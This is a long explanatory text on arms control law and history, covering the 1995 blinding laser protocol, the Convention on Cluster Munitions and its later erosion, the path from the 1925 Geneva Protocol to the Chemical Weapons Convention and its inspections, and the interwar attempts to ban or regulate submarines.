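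Doswald-Beck maintains that the protocol still forbids deliberate blinding, and several governments recorded the same interpretation. Their reading is reasonable, because the protocol requires precautions against blinding, and an army that aims rangefinders at people's eyes is not taking them. But that duty falls on the state, as Britain and the United States wanted, and the protocol has no rule that applies directly to the soldier using the rangefinder.

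### The wording of the 1995 protocol

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. France took this to mean designed exclusively to blind, and Britain would have preferred "primarily". The United States said the phrase also covered lasers for which blinding was one function among several. Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have avoided the ban by giving a blinding laser a second use, such as jamming tank sights. The ICRC urged delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did, so the ban applies to lasers even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". The ban still depends on what the designers intended, which outsiders can seldom prove.

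For the ban to apply, the blindness must affect "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The United States wanted this wording to keep lasers that attack optical equipment legal. The distinction makes sense for a camera, because the beam destroys the sensor while the operator watches a screen. With binoculars, however, the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and blinds the user. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental. This gap in the ban is somewhat narrower in practice, because a laser that could blind someone using binoculars several kilometres away could also blind the naked eye at several hundred metres.

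The blindness must also be permanent, which the protocol defines as an irreversible loss of sight that is seriously disabling. It sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person below that threshold cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a more severe injury.

John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that the scale was unsuitable. It measures how blurred vision is, which is useful for cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. A few delegations insisted on a number to establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed one. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier blinded in one eye by a laser who sees well with the other does not count as blind under the protocol.

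Another article excuses blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Armies could therefore still lawfully have:

- rangefinders, target markers and lasers for communication or training, even if they sometimes blinded people by accident
- lasers to attack cameras, sights and other sensors
- lasers to destroy drones, missiles or vehicles
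- dazzlers, which stop a person from seeing for a short time
- stocks of blinding lasers, as long as nobody used or transferred them.

Whether a laser counts as a dazzler or a blinding laser depends partly on distance, because any laser that dazzles at long range will blind permanently at a shorter one. British warships carried a "Laser Dazzle Sight" in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck counts it as the only blinding laser that any armed force had deployed.

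Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four states objected that this would require inspections, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria had more success with a ban on transfers, after pointing out that without one, a party might supply the weapon to a state outside the protocol.

At first, governments went further than the text required. The Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel its rifle laser on 5 October 1995, while delegates were still in Vienna, and Norinco seemed to have taken its laser off the market. The Army could have argued that the protocol allowed a weapon meant to target optical sights, so the stigma against blinding probably had some effect. But blinding lasers added little to what armies could do with rifles and anti-sensor lasers.

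### The Oslo process and the meaning of "unacceptable harm"

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Armies valued it for attacking troops and vehicles spread over open ground, and used it in large numbers from the 1960s. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill people decades later, as they still do in Laos.

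In November 2006 the parties to the CCW could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the CCW, on the Ottawa model. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments committed to finishing the treaty by the end of 2008. It would prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase they repeated a year later in a declaration from Wellington, as quoted in a conference document.

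The phrase "unacceptable harm" allowed governments with different aims to join the same process. Campaigners thought all cluster munitions caused such harm. Several European governments thought only the unreliable ones did, and hoped to keep those with a self-destruct device.

Campaigners responded by reversing the burden of proof, as they had with mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls challenging governments to show that any particular cluster munition was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm. Evidence from Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon made this hard. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine clearance organisation, found that around 10% of submunitions had failed to explode on impact and that a quarter of the self-destructing ones had not worked as intended. Britain had wanted to keep a self-destructing type, the M85, but gave it up during the final negotiations in Dublin.

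The Dublin conference ended on 30 May 2008, when 107 states adopted the treaty. It prohibits about as many acts as the mine ban. In the copy published by the UK Government, parties promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to help anyone else do so. These promises apply to all cluster munitions, not only those that cause "unacceptable harm". But negotiators put exceptions into the definition of a cluster munition, so some weapons that scatter submunitions stay legal.

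### Five conditions for staying outside the ban

The official text held by the United Nations defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (material that confuses radar), those designed only for air defence, and those with electrical or electronic effects. It also leaves out some weapons for use against ground targets, but these must meet five conditions together. As the Government of Canada lists them in its own law:

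- the munition contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself
- each has an electronic feature to deactivate itself, for example when a battery runs down.

Suppose a company designs an anti-tank rocket, the Kestrel, and tries several versions.

| Version | Submunitions | Weight of each | Seeks a single target | Self-destruction | Self-deactivation | Result |
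|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 kg | Yes | Electronic | Electronic | Banned: too many |
| B | 9 | 3.5 kg | Yes | Electronic | Electronic | Banned: too light |
| C | 9 | 5 kg | Yes | Mechanical | Electronic | Banned: wrong mechanism |
| D | 9 | 5 kg | Yes | Electronic | Electronic | Allowed |
| E | 9 | 21 kg | No | None | None | Allowed |

Version D meets all five conditions. Version E meets only two, but the definition doesn't cover it because its submunitions are too heavy. The general law of war still applies to both.

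None of the treaty's conditions sets a maximum failure rate, so it would still allow version D if 15% of the submunitions failed to explode. An army that fired 100 of these rockets would leave 135 unexploded submunitions, most of them probably inactive once their batteries ran down. The American M26 rocket, which the treaty bans, carries 644 submunitions, so 100 M26s would leave 9,660 unexploded at the same failure rate. Much of the protection for civilians therefore comes from the limit on the number of submunitions, which does not depend on a manufacturer's test results.

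The conditions excluded most weapons that European governments had hoped to keep. The French Ogre shell scattered 63 self-destructing submunitions of 244 grams each over one to two hectares. According to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), these were too many and too light to meet the conditions, and France withdrew the shell from service in connection with signing the treaty. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS shells, which each carry two sensor-guided anti-tank submunitions, met the conditions and stayed in service.

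It is fair to object that the exclusion suits rich armies, which can afford sensors, and that the states that owned such shells helped to write it. But it is much narrower than the exceptions for lasers, and easier to check. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions and look for the electronics, whereas a dispute over whether a laser was "specifically designed" to blind may depend on what its designers intended.

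### Fighting alongside states that kept the weapon

The ban on assistance worried America's allies because the United States was keeping its cluster munitions. A British or Canadian officer in a joint headquarters might break the treaty by helping to plan an operation in which American aircraft dropped them. The negotiators added Article 21, which allows parties to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states outside the treaty that might use the weapons, a provision the mine treaty lacks.

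Article 21 does not allow a party to make, store, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or to expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. The party must also tell its allies about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

If a Canadian unit under attack calls for artillery support and an American battery outside its command fires cluster shells, Canada has not broken the treaty, because the Americans chose the shells. Canada would have broken it if the choice had been the Canadian officer's alone and the officer had asked for cluster shells. Campaigners and some governments disagree about an officer who recommends cluster shells to an American commander, who then decides. The campaigners say the ban on assistance covers this, while the governments say Article 21 allows it because the officer did not control the choice. Canada's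 own law is permissive, and lets Canadian commanders direct joint operations in which an ally may use the weapons.

Without a clause like this, several NATO members would probably have stayed out. But it also meant that their soldiers could keep benefiting from a weapon their governments had renounced.

### The rival draft of 2011

The large military powers preferred to negotiate in the CCW, where they could block anything they disliked. Almost seven weeks of talks there in 2008 produced no agreement, but the talks continued for another three years. The review conference of November 2011 considered a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones if they had a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, or if no more than 1% of their submunitions failed. States could also have delayed compliance for up to 12 years. The draft would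 have allowed the Ogre and all the banned versions of the Kestrel.

The United States argued that the draft, unlike the 2008 treaty, would bind the states that owned most of the world's cluster munitions. It said that about a third of its stockpile would become illegal at once. Opponents answered that these weapons were more than thirty years old and due for disposal anyway.

About fifty governments rejected the text, with support from the ICRC and campaigners. They pointed out that states had never followed a humanitarian ban with a weaker treaty on the same weapon. Under the new treaty, a government could have used newer cluster munitions and claimed to be complying with international law, and the stigma against the weapon would have weakened. Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule for weak treaties, but here it allowed them and their allies to block one, and the conference ended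 without agreement.

Later American policy gives some support to their distrust of long delays. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1% or less, but in 2017 it dropped the deadline. But a treaty would have been harder to drop than a policy. The old shells that the United States later sent to Ukraine had no self-destruct device, and the draft might have taken them out of service by the mid-2020s.

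Rejecting the draft also left states outside the 2008 ban with no treaty rules specific to the use of cluster munitions. By contrast, a state that leaves the mine ban is usually still bound by the 1996 protocol.

### Transfers to Ukraine and Lithuania's withdrawal

Russia and Ukraine never joined the treaty, and both have used cluster munitions since 2022. In July 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine. It said that no more than 2.35% of the submunitions in the shells it was sending would fail to explode, and Ukraine promised to record where it fired them and to keep them away from towns. The two governments had in effect agreed on rules for using the weapons, with no inspectors to check compliance. The United States had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025).

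Lithuania passed a law on 26 July 2024 approving its withdrawal from the cluster munition ban (Cluster Munition Coalition, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2024 Major Findings*, 2024). The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, after six months' notice. The government argued that it needed every means of deterring Russia, although it had never owned cluster munitions. No state had left the convention before, and the ICRC said that none had ever denounced a global humanitarian treaty. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Within a year, Lithuania and four other states left the mine ban. Fear of Russia is enough to explain both decisions, but Lithuania had shown that a government could leave such a treaty with few consequences.

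### The 2026 figures

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports at least 1,063 casualties from cluster munitions in 2025, a total that few other years on record have exceeded. Civilians made up 87% of the casualties whose status was known. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of the 1,063 to attacks and 117 to submunitions left behind by earlier attacks. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that all the casualties from attacks were in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

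The parties' own record is good. None has verifiably used the weapon since 2008, and 42 of them have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions and 179 million submunitions. Few of them have fought a large land war in that time, which makes their restraint weaker evidence of the ban's effect. But many of the destroyed munitions belonged to NATO armies that could otherwise have used them or given them to Ukraine.

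States outside the treaty show much less restraint. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Thailand, Myanmar, Russia and Ukraine all used cluster munitions. Israel, which had said in 2020 that its last manufacturer had stopped making them, resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) urged Congress and the administration to stop buying cluster munitions. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counted 131 votes in favour, while the Monitor gives 138.

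The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties, the same number as in 2024, because Vanuatu joined after Lithuania left. Their review conference in Laos in September 2026 condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026).

A planned sale will test how seriously the parties take the ban on assistance. Türkiye has asked for American permission to transfer tens of thousands of old US-made cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). The package includes 2,524 M26 rockets containing more than 1.6 million submunitions. bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* reports that the two countries were still negotiating. Türkiye and Ukraine are not parties to the treaty, but Bulgaria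 is, and the plan involves Bulgarian companies.

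## Chemical weapons: how a ban on use became a ban on possession with inspections

The laser protocol lets armies keep a weapon they have promised not to use. Governments had a similar arrangement for poison gas for almost seventy years. In 1925 they banned its use in war, and several then built large stocks so that they could retaliate. In 1993 they agreed to destroy the stocks and let foreign inspectors into civilian chemical plants. They could not close those plants, because many of the chemicals used to make poison gas are also used to make plastics, pesticides and ink.

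### The 1899 declaration and the First World War

At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (text published by the ICRC). No army had such a shell, and delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter, according to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*. The promise applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. Britain acceded in August 1907 (diplomatic note, FCDO treaty archive, 1907), but the United States never did.

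The wording left room for evasion. A shell that also scattered metal fragments arguably did not have gas as its "sole object", and the declaration did not mention gas released without a projectile. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, and both sides began firing it in shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, a small share of the war's military deaths, and injured around a million more.

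The declaration had failed completely, but it still helped later negotiators. Price and Tannenwald argue that diplomats found each new ban easier to accept because they could present it as restating an old rule. They also say that after the war, chemical companies and army gas departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, but the campaign backfired by frightening the public into wanting a ban.

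At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like other weapons and forbidding only its use against cities and other groups of civilians. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban instead. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, according to *Primary Documents*, an archive of First World War texts.

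### The Geneva Protocol as a promise not to strike first

In 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. France suggested banning its use instead, and Poland had bacteriological weapons added. The resulting protocol, reprinted in NTI's *Geneva Protocol* (1925), condemns the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". This wording closed the loophole for gas released from cylinders. The protocol does not ban making or storing the weapons, and it has no system of verification.

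Many governments joined the protocol with reservations. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* lists those of the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930, which accepted the ban only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it. If Germany had used gas on Soviet troops in 1942, Britain could therefore have lawfully used it on German troops and on those of Germany's ally Italy. NTI, an American research group that works on weapons of mass destruction, judges that these reservations made the protocol a no-first-use agreement.

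A promise not to strike first gives a government a reason to keep stocks, because a threat to retaliate is hardly credible without them. The protocol also had no means of enforcement. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties, and the other parties did little in response.

### Why armies did not use gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany both prepared for gas warfare, and Germany secretly developed nerve agents that the Allies did not have. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale in its extermination camps, but neither country deliberately used it against the other in battle. Historians and political scientists have offered several explanations.

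Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. British planners worried about gas attacks on their cities, and in 1943 a German chemist told Hitler, wrongly, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. States that used gas between the 1930s and the 1980s mostly chose opponents who could not retaliate with gas, such as Ethiopia, China and, at first, Iran.

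Price and Tannenwald reply that armies have also refrained when they had no retaliation to fear. They cite the wars in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam, and especially the American campaign against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective. Some of these examples are weak, since the United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Japan could have retaliated against China, an American ally. Price and Tannenwald also ask why the fear of retaliation prevented gas attacks but not the bombing of cities, which an enemy could retaliate against just as easily. They think decades of treaties and public revulsion had set gas apart as a weapon a state might choose never to use.

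The limited military usefulness of chemical weapons is a weaker explanation. Gas depends on the wind, troops can wear masks, and contaminated ground slows an attacker. But according to a 1939 British review, chemical troops would do more in the next war than they had in the last.

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) compares gas with the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on merchant ships. All three carried a stigma in the 1930s, but only the restraint on gas held, while restraint on the other two collapsed soon after the war began. Stigma alone cannot explain this difference, which Legro attributes to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German officers wanted fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came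 with gas, and the Royal Air Force did not want it to displace high explosives and incendiaries from its bombers.

This theory makes a prediction about accidents. If a service dislikes a weapon, it should play down an enemy's apparent use of it, while a service that likes the weapon should treat the same incident as a reason to escalate. The incidents involving gas fit well:

- In September 1939, Polish mustard gas killed and injured German soldiers at a bridge in Jasło. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
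- In 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided the evidence was too thin.
- In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. Gas drifted over the town, and Legro puts the civilian deaths at about 1,000. The Allies tried to keep it secret.
- At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

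Legro compares military culture with three other theories of accidental escalation in seven cases. Culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes. The theory that armed forces always push for escalation correctly predicts three, and the other two theories, which stress the confusion of battle and the fear of a surprise attack, correctly predict two each. But Legro coded the cases himself, and the comparison leaves out stigma and deliberate deterrence, the main rival explanations in the case of gas.

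British policy towards Japan is a better test of deterrence. In 1942 Britain had strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, but ignored it partly because India was vulnerable to gas attack. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

Scholars still disagree about why armies were so poorly prepared to use gas. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to legal and moral opposition, and Legro to military habit. Legro has better evidence on how officers handled incidents. But stigma helps to explain why governments treated using gas as a special decision, and nobody can rule out that deterrence restrained Britain and Germany.

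### How governments came to ban possession

Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 it used gas to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. A conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the 1925 ban on use, as NTI notes, and added urgency to talks on a complete ban in the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, yet it finished the text in 1992, so consensus does not always lead to weak rules.

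A ban on possession seems to have become possible because the main owners of chemical weapons were willing to give them up. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making them and to destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush renounced the right to retaliate with gas. American commanders had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones, while much of their gas was old and some of it was leaking. States that relied on gas as a cheap deterrent were less willing. Egypt, Syria and North Korea stayed out of the new convention, and Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones.

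The low usefulness of chemical weapons therefore explains the timing of the 1993 ban better than it explains restraint in the Second World War. The stigma had existed for decades without leading anyone to destroy the stocks, but it had changed what governments could say. In the 1920s, US Senator David Reed could argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. When Iraq finally admitted using gas in 1988, its leaders claimed self-defence and said they supported the general prohibition.

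### Intent and quantity in the 1993 convention

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Parties may never develop, make, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in response to a gas attack, and must destroy any they have. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) contrasts the Convention's words "never under any circumstances" with the old reservations to the Protocol, most of which governments have since withdrawn.

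The convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas, and policing. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb meant to poison people. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

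The convention considers quantity as well as intent, whereas the laser protocol relies on intent alone. Inspectors can measure quantity, so a factory that uses five tonnes of an ingredient a year and stores 500 would need to explain the excess.

Because inspectors cannot check every chemical, the convention lists the most worrying ones in three schedules.

| Schedule | Contents | Example | Declaration and routine inspection |
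|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives with few peaceful uses | Sarin | A country may hold one tonne at most; inspectors visit the few declared production sites |
| 2 | Risky chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | For most ingredients, declaration above 1 tonne a year and inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year and inspection above 200 |

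The schedules determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. The ban itself is broader because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chlorine, which is in none of the schedules.

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and an ingredient of mustard gas. A textile company that uses half a tonne a year does not have to declare it. At eight tonnes, the company must report the amount to its government, which passes the figure to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At twelve tonnes, the OPCW may inspect the plant at 48 hours' notice. Inspectors may spend up to four days comparing the declaration with records and equipment and looking for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The company may not export thiodiglycol to a country outside the convention. Any amount the company sets aside for making mustard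 gas is a chemical weapon, even if it is below these thresholds.

In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. His case shows why the convention defines chemical weapons by the purpose a chemical is intended for, since thiodiglycol was an ordinary industrial product.

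### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. Any party that suspects another of hiding a site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that party's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours, so the suspected state has no veto.

The inspected state keeps some control through what the convention calls managed access. It can cover equipment, switch off computers, or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show it is complying. Vaynman and Volpe report in *Dual Use Deception* that chemical companies had pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

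No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. The power to request one may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a determined government.

### When inspections make a deal possible

Inspectors who can find hidden weapons can often find other secrets too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem. In the model, one state might arm in secret, and its rival decides whether to trust an agreement, arm in response or attack. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

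A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can conflict. Suppose a year of secret work costs a state 2 units and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon worth 60. Cheating for a year then gains the state 10 units on average (20% of 60, minus 2). The agreement is worth 20 units to the state, which loses it if the weapon appears or if inspectors detect the programme. Suppose inspectors detect an unfinished programme 37.5% of the time. The chance of losing the agreement is then 20% plus 37.5% of the remaining 80%, or 50%. The expected loss is therefore 10 units, just enough to cancel the gain.

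The rival gets 50 from keeping the agreement and 30 from attacking without inside information. If each ten percentage points of detection also reveal secrets that add 4 to the value of an attack, the rival gains more by keeping the agreement until detection reaches 50%. Inspections that catch between 37.5% and 50% of cheating would suit both sides. But if each ten points add 8, the upper limit falls to 25%, below the 37.5% minimum, and no level of inspection works. If the rival's spies and satellites alone could detect 40% of cheating, the two states would need no inspections.

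Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspections. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles only after the Americans dropped their demand to inspect anywhere at any time. One new method was a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

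The theory fits these cases closely, though in Iraq's case, fear for the regime is hard to separate from other motives. Coe and Vaynman do not test the theory on the 1993 convention, but it suggests why states accepted inspections. Most of the sites were civilian plants with few military secrets, and managed access gave the other sites some protection. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book, adds that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible. The Soviet Union's acceptance of challenge inspections in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, seems to be an example.

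### Telling a weapons plant from a pesticide plant

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies are hardest to inspect without exposing secrets. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is widespread. Agreements should be easiest when military uses are distinct and the technology is rare, as with long-range missiles after 1970. Cyber weapons, which are widespread and hard to tell from civilian technology, fall into what they call a "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to be very hard to control for similar reasons.

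They apply their theory to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 episodes. They judge support to be strong in 23, moderate in one and neutral in five. Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian products, but only specialised military units handle them, so armies could admit inspectors without exposing much else. This matches the 1993 agreement to ban possession and allow inspections.

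Biological weapons fit the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe give them the same scores as chemical weapons for the period since 1953: hard to distinguish, rare in armies and widespread in the economy. Yet they place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it. The 1972 biological convention has no inspections, while the chemical one has thousands of pages of declarations and a permanent inspectorate. The two scores cannot explain the difference. Quantity may explain part of it, since a militarily useful stock of gas runs to many tonnes, whereas a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one within days.

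### Destroyed stocks and new attacks

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original 2007 deadline. Japan is still clearing chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China in 1945. The convention has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

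These figures cover only what governments admitted to owning. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and much of the world was outraged. That now looks too hopeful, because international investigators have attributed at least nine later attacks with sarin or chlorine to Syrian government forces. The government denied those too, as Price would expect, but the stigma did not prevent the attacks. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in 2025 the OPCW suspected that there were more than 100 undeclared sites to examine.

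Russia declared its stocks destroyed in 2017, but the following year a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and in 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that such attacks had become common. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare.

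In February 2026, Britain and four other European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Russia denied this too. Epibatidine is not in the schedules, so no company has to declare it by name, but using it to kill someone still breaches the general purpose criterion.

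## Submarines and nuclear weapons: how attempts at prohibition gave way to rules

The main owners of poison gas agreed to destroy it when they had little use for it, but submarines and nuclear weapons remained valuable to the states that had them. In both cases a leading power proposed abolition soon after a world war, other powers refused its terms, and governments later settled for rules. The submarine rules collapsed in the next war, while limits on nuclear weapons lasted in one form or another for more than half a century.

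### Britain's attempt to abolish the submarine

German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War, often without warning. In 1921 the five main victorious powers met in Washington to limit their navies, and Britain asked the others to abolish submarines. Lord Lee, who headed the Admiralty, said that if the others scrapped their submarines, Britain would scrap its own fleet, which he described as the largest in the world.

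Britain's humanitarian case for abolishing submarines closely matched its interests. In a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, a New Zealand delegate wrote that only nine or ten German submarines had usually operated near British coasts at any one time, yet Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them. Abolition would have protected Britain, which had the strongest surface fleet, from a cheap weapon that had nearly starved it. Douglas recounts in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that an American naval officer made much the same point before the conference.

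The other four powers wanted to keep their submarines. France called them a defensive weapon for countries that could not afford many battleships, and said the war was a reason to condemn the Germans, not the submarine. Japan's delegate argued that any weapon could become illegitimate if a navy used it without restriction. Italy doubted that five navies could settle a question that affected so many others. The United States had favoured abolition three years earlier in Paris, but now wanted submarines to defend its Pacific islands against Japan.

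Lee suspected that France really wanted submarines to attack British trade. He read out passages from a French naval journal in which an officer, Captain Castex, justified the German campaign and looked forward to the overthrow of British sea power. A French admiral called the article a "monstrosity" and disowned it.

After abolition failed, the delegates could not agree on limits either. The United States proposed 60,000 tons of submarines each for itself and Britain, with the other three navies staying at their existing levels. France had about 31,000 tons and insisted on the right to 90,000. Britain then refused any limit on the smaller warships it would need to hunt submarines. The conference capped battleships and aircraft carriers, but the dispute over submarines left the powers free to build as many cruisers and destroyers as they liked.

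### From a ban on the weapon to rules for its use

Elihu Root, an American delegate, offered a substitute for a ban, and the five powers signed it in February 1922. *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (U.S. State Department, 1922) applied the old rules for surface warships to submarines. A submarine had to order a merchant ship to stop for a search, and could not sink it until the crew and passengers were safe. If it could not meet these conditions, it had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke the rules, even under orders, could be tried as if for piracy.

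The treaty went further in its fourth article, where the powers recognised the "practical impossibility" of using submarines against merchant shipping without breaking the rules, and so banned that use entirely. Like the ban on gas in the same treaty, the submarine rules never took effect, because France refused to ratify. Douglas quotes two American admirals who expected little of the treaty. William Sims thought that any nation facing defeat would use submarines to save itself, and William Pratt compared the treaty to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and said it was "made to be broken".

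Britain tried again to ban submarines in London in 1930, this time with American support, but France and Japan again refused. The London treaty instead limited Britain, the United States and Japan to 52,700 tons of submarines each. Its Article 22 kept the rules on stopping ships and saving crews, but left out the piracy clause and the ban on attacking trade. The rest of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 remained in force, and governments restated it word for word in a separate protocol that November. According to a minister in the House of Commons, the protocol had 11 signatories and 37 other parties by July 1938 (Hansard, 1938).

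Over eight years, the proposal changed from a ban on submarines to a ban on one use of them, and then to rules of conduct. But the rules of 1930 were nearly as strict in practice as the ban they replaced, because a submarine's advantage was its ability to hide.

Suppose a submarine with a crew of 45 meets a freighter carrying 60 people, 300 miles from land in a winter gale. The submarine must surface and signal the freighter to stop. The freighter can radio its position, and if it has a gun, a single hit may leave the submarine unable to dive. Even if the freighter stops, the submarine has no room for 60 people and no spare sailors to take the ship into port. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather, nearby land or another ship makes them safe. A cruiser could have taken everyone aboard and sunk the freighter, but the submarine's captain must let it go.

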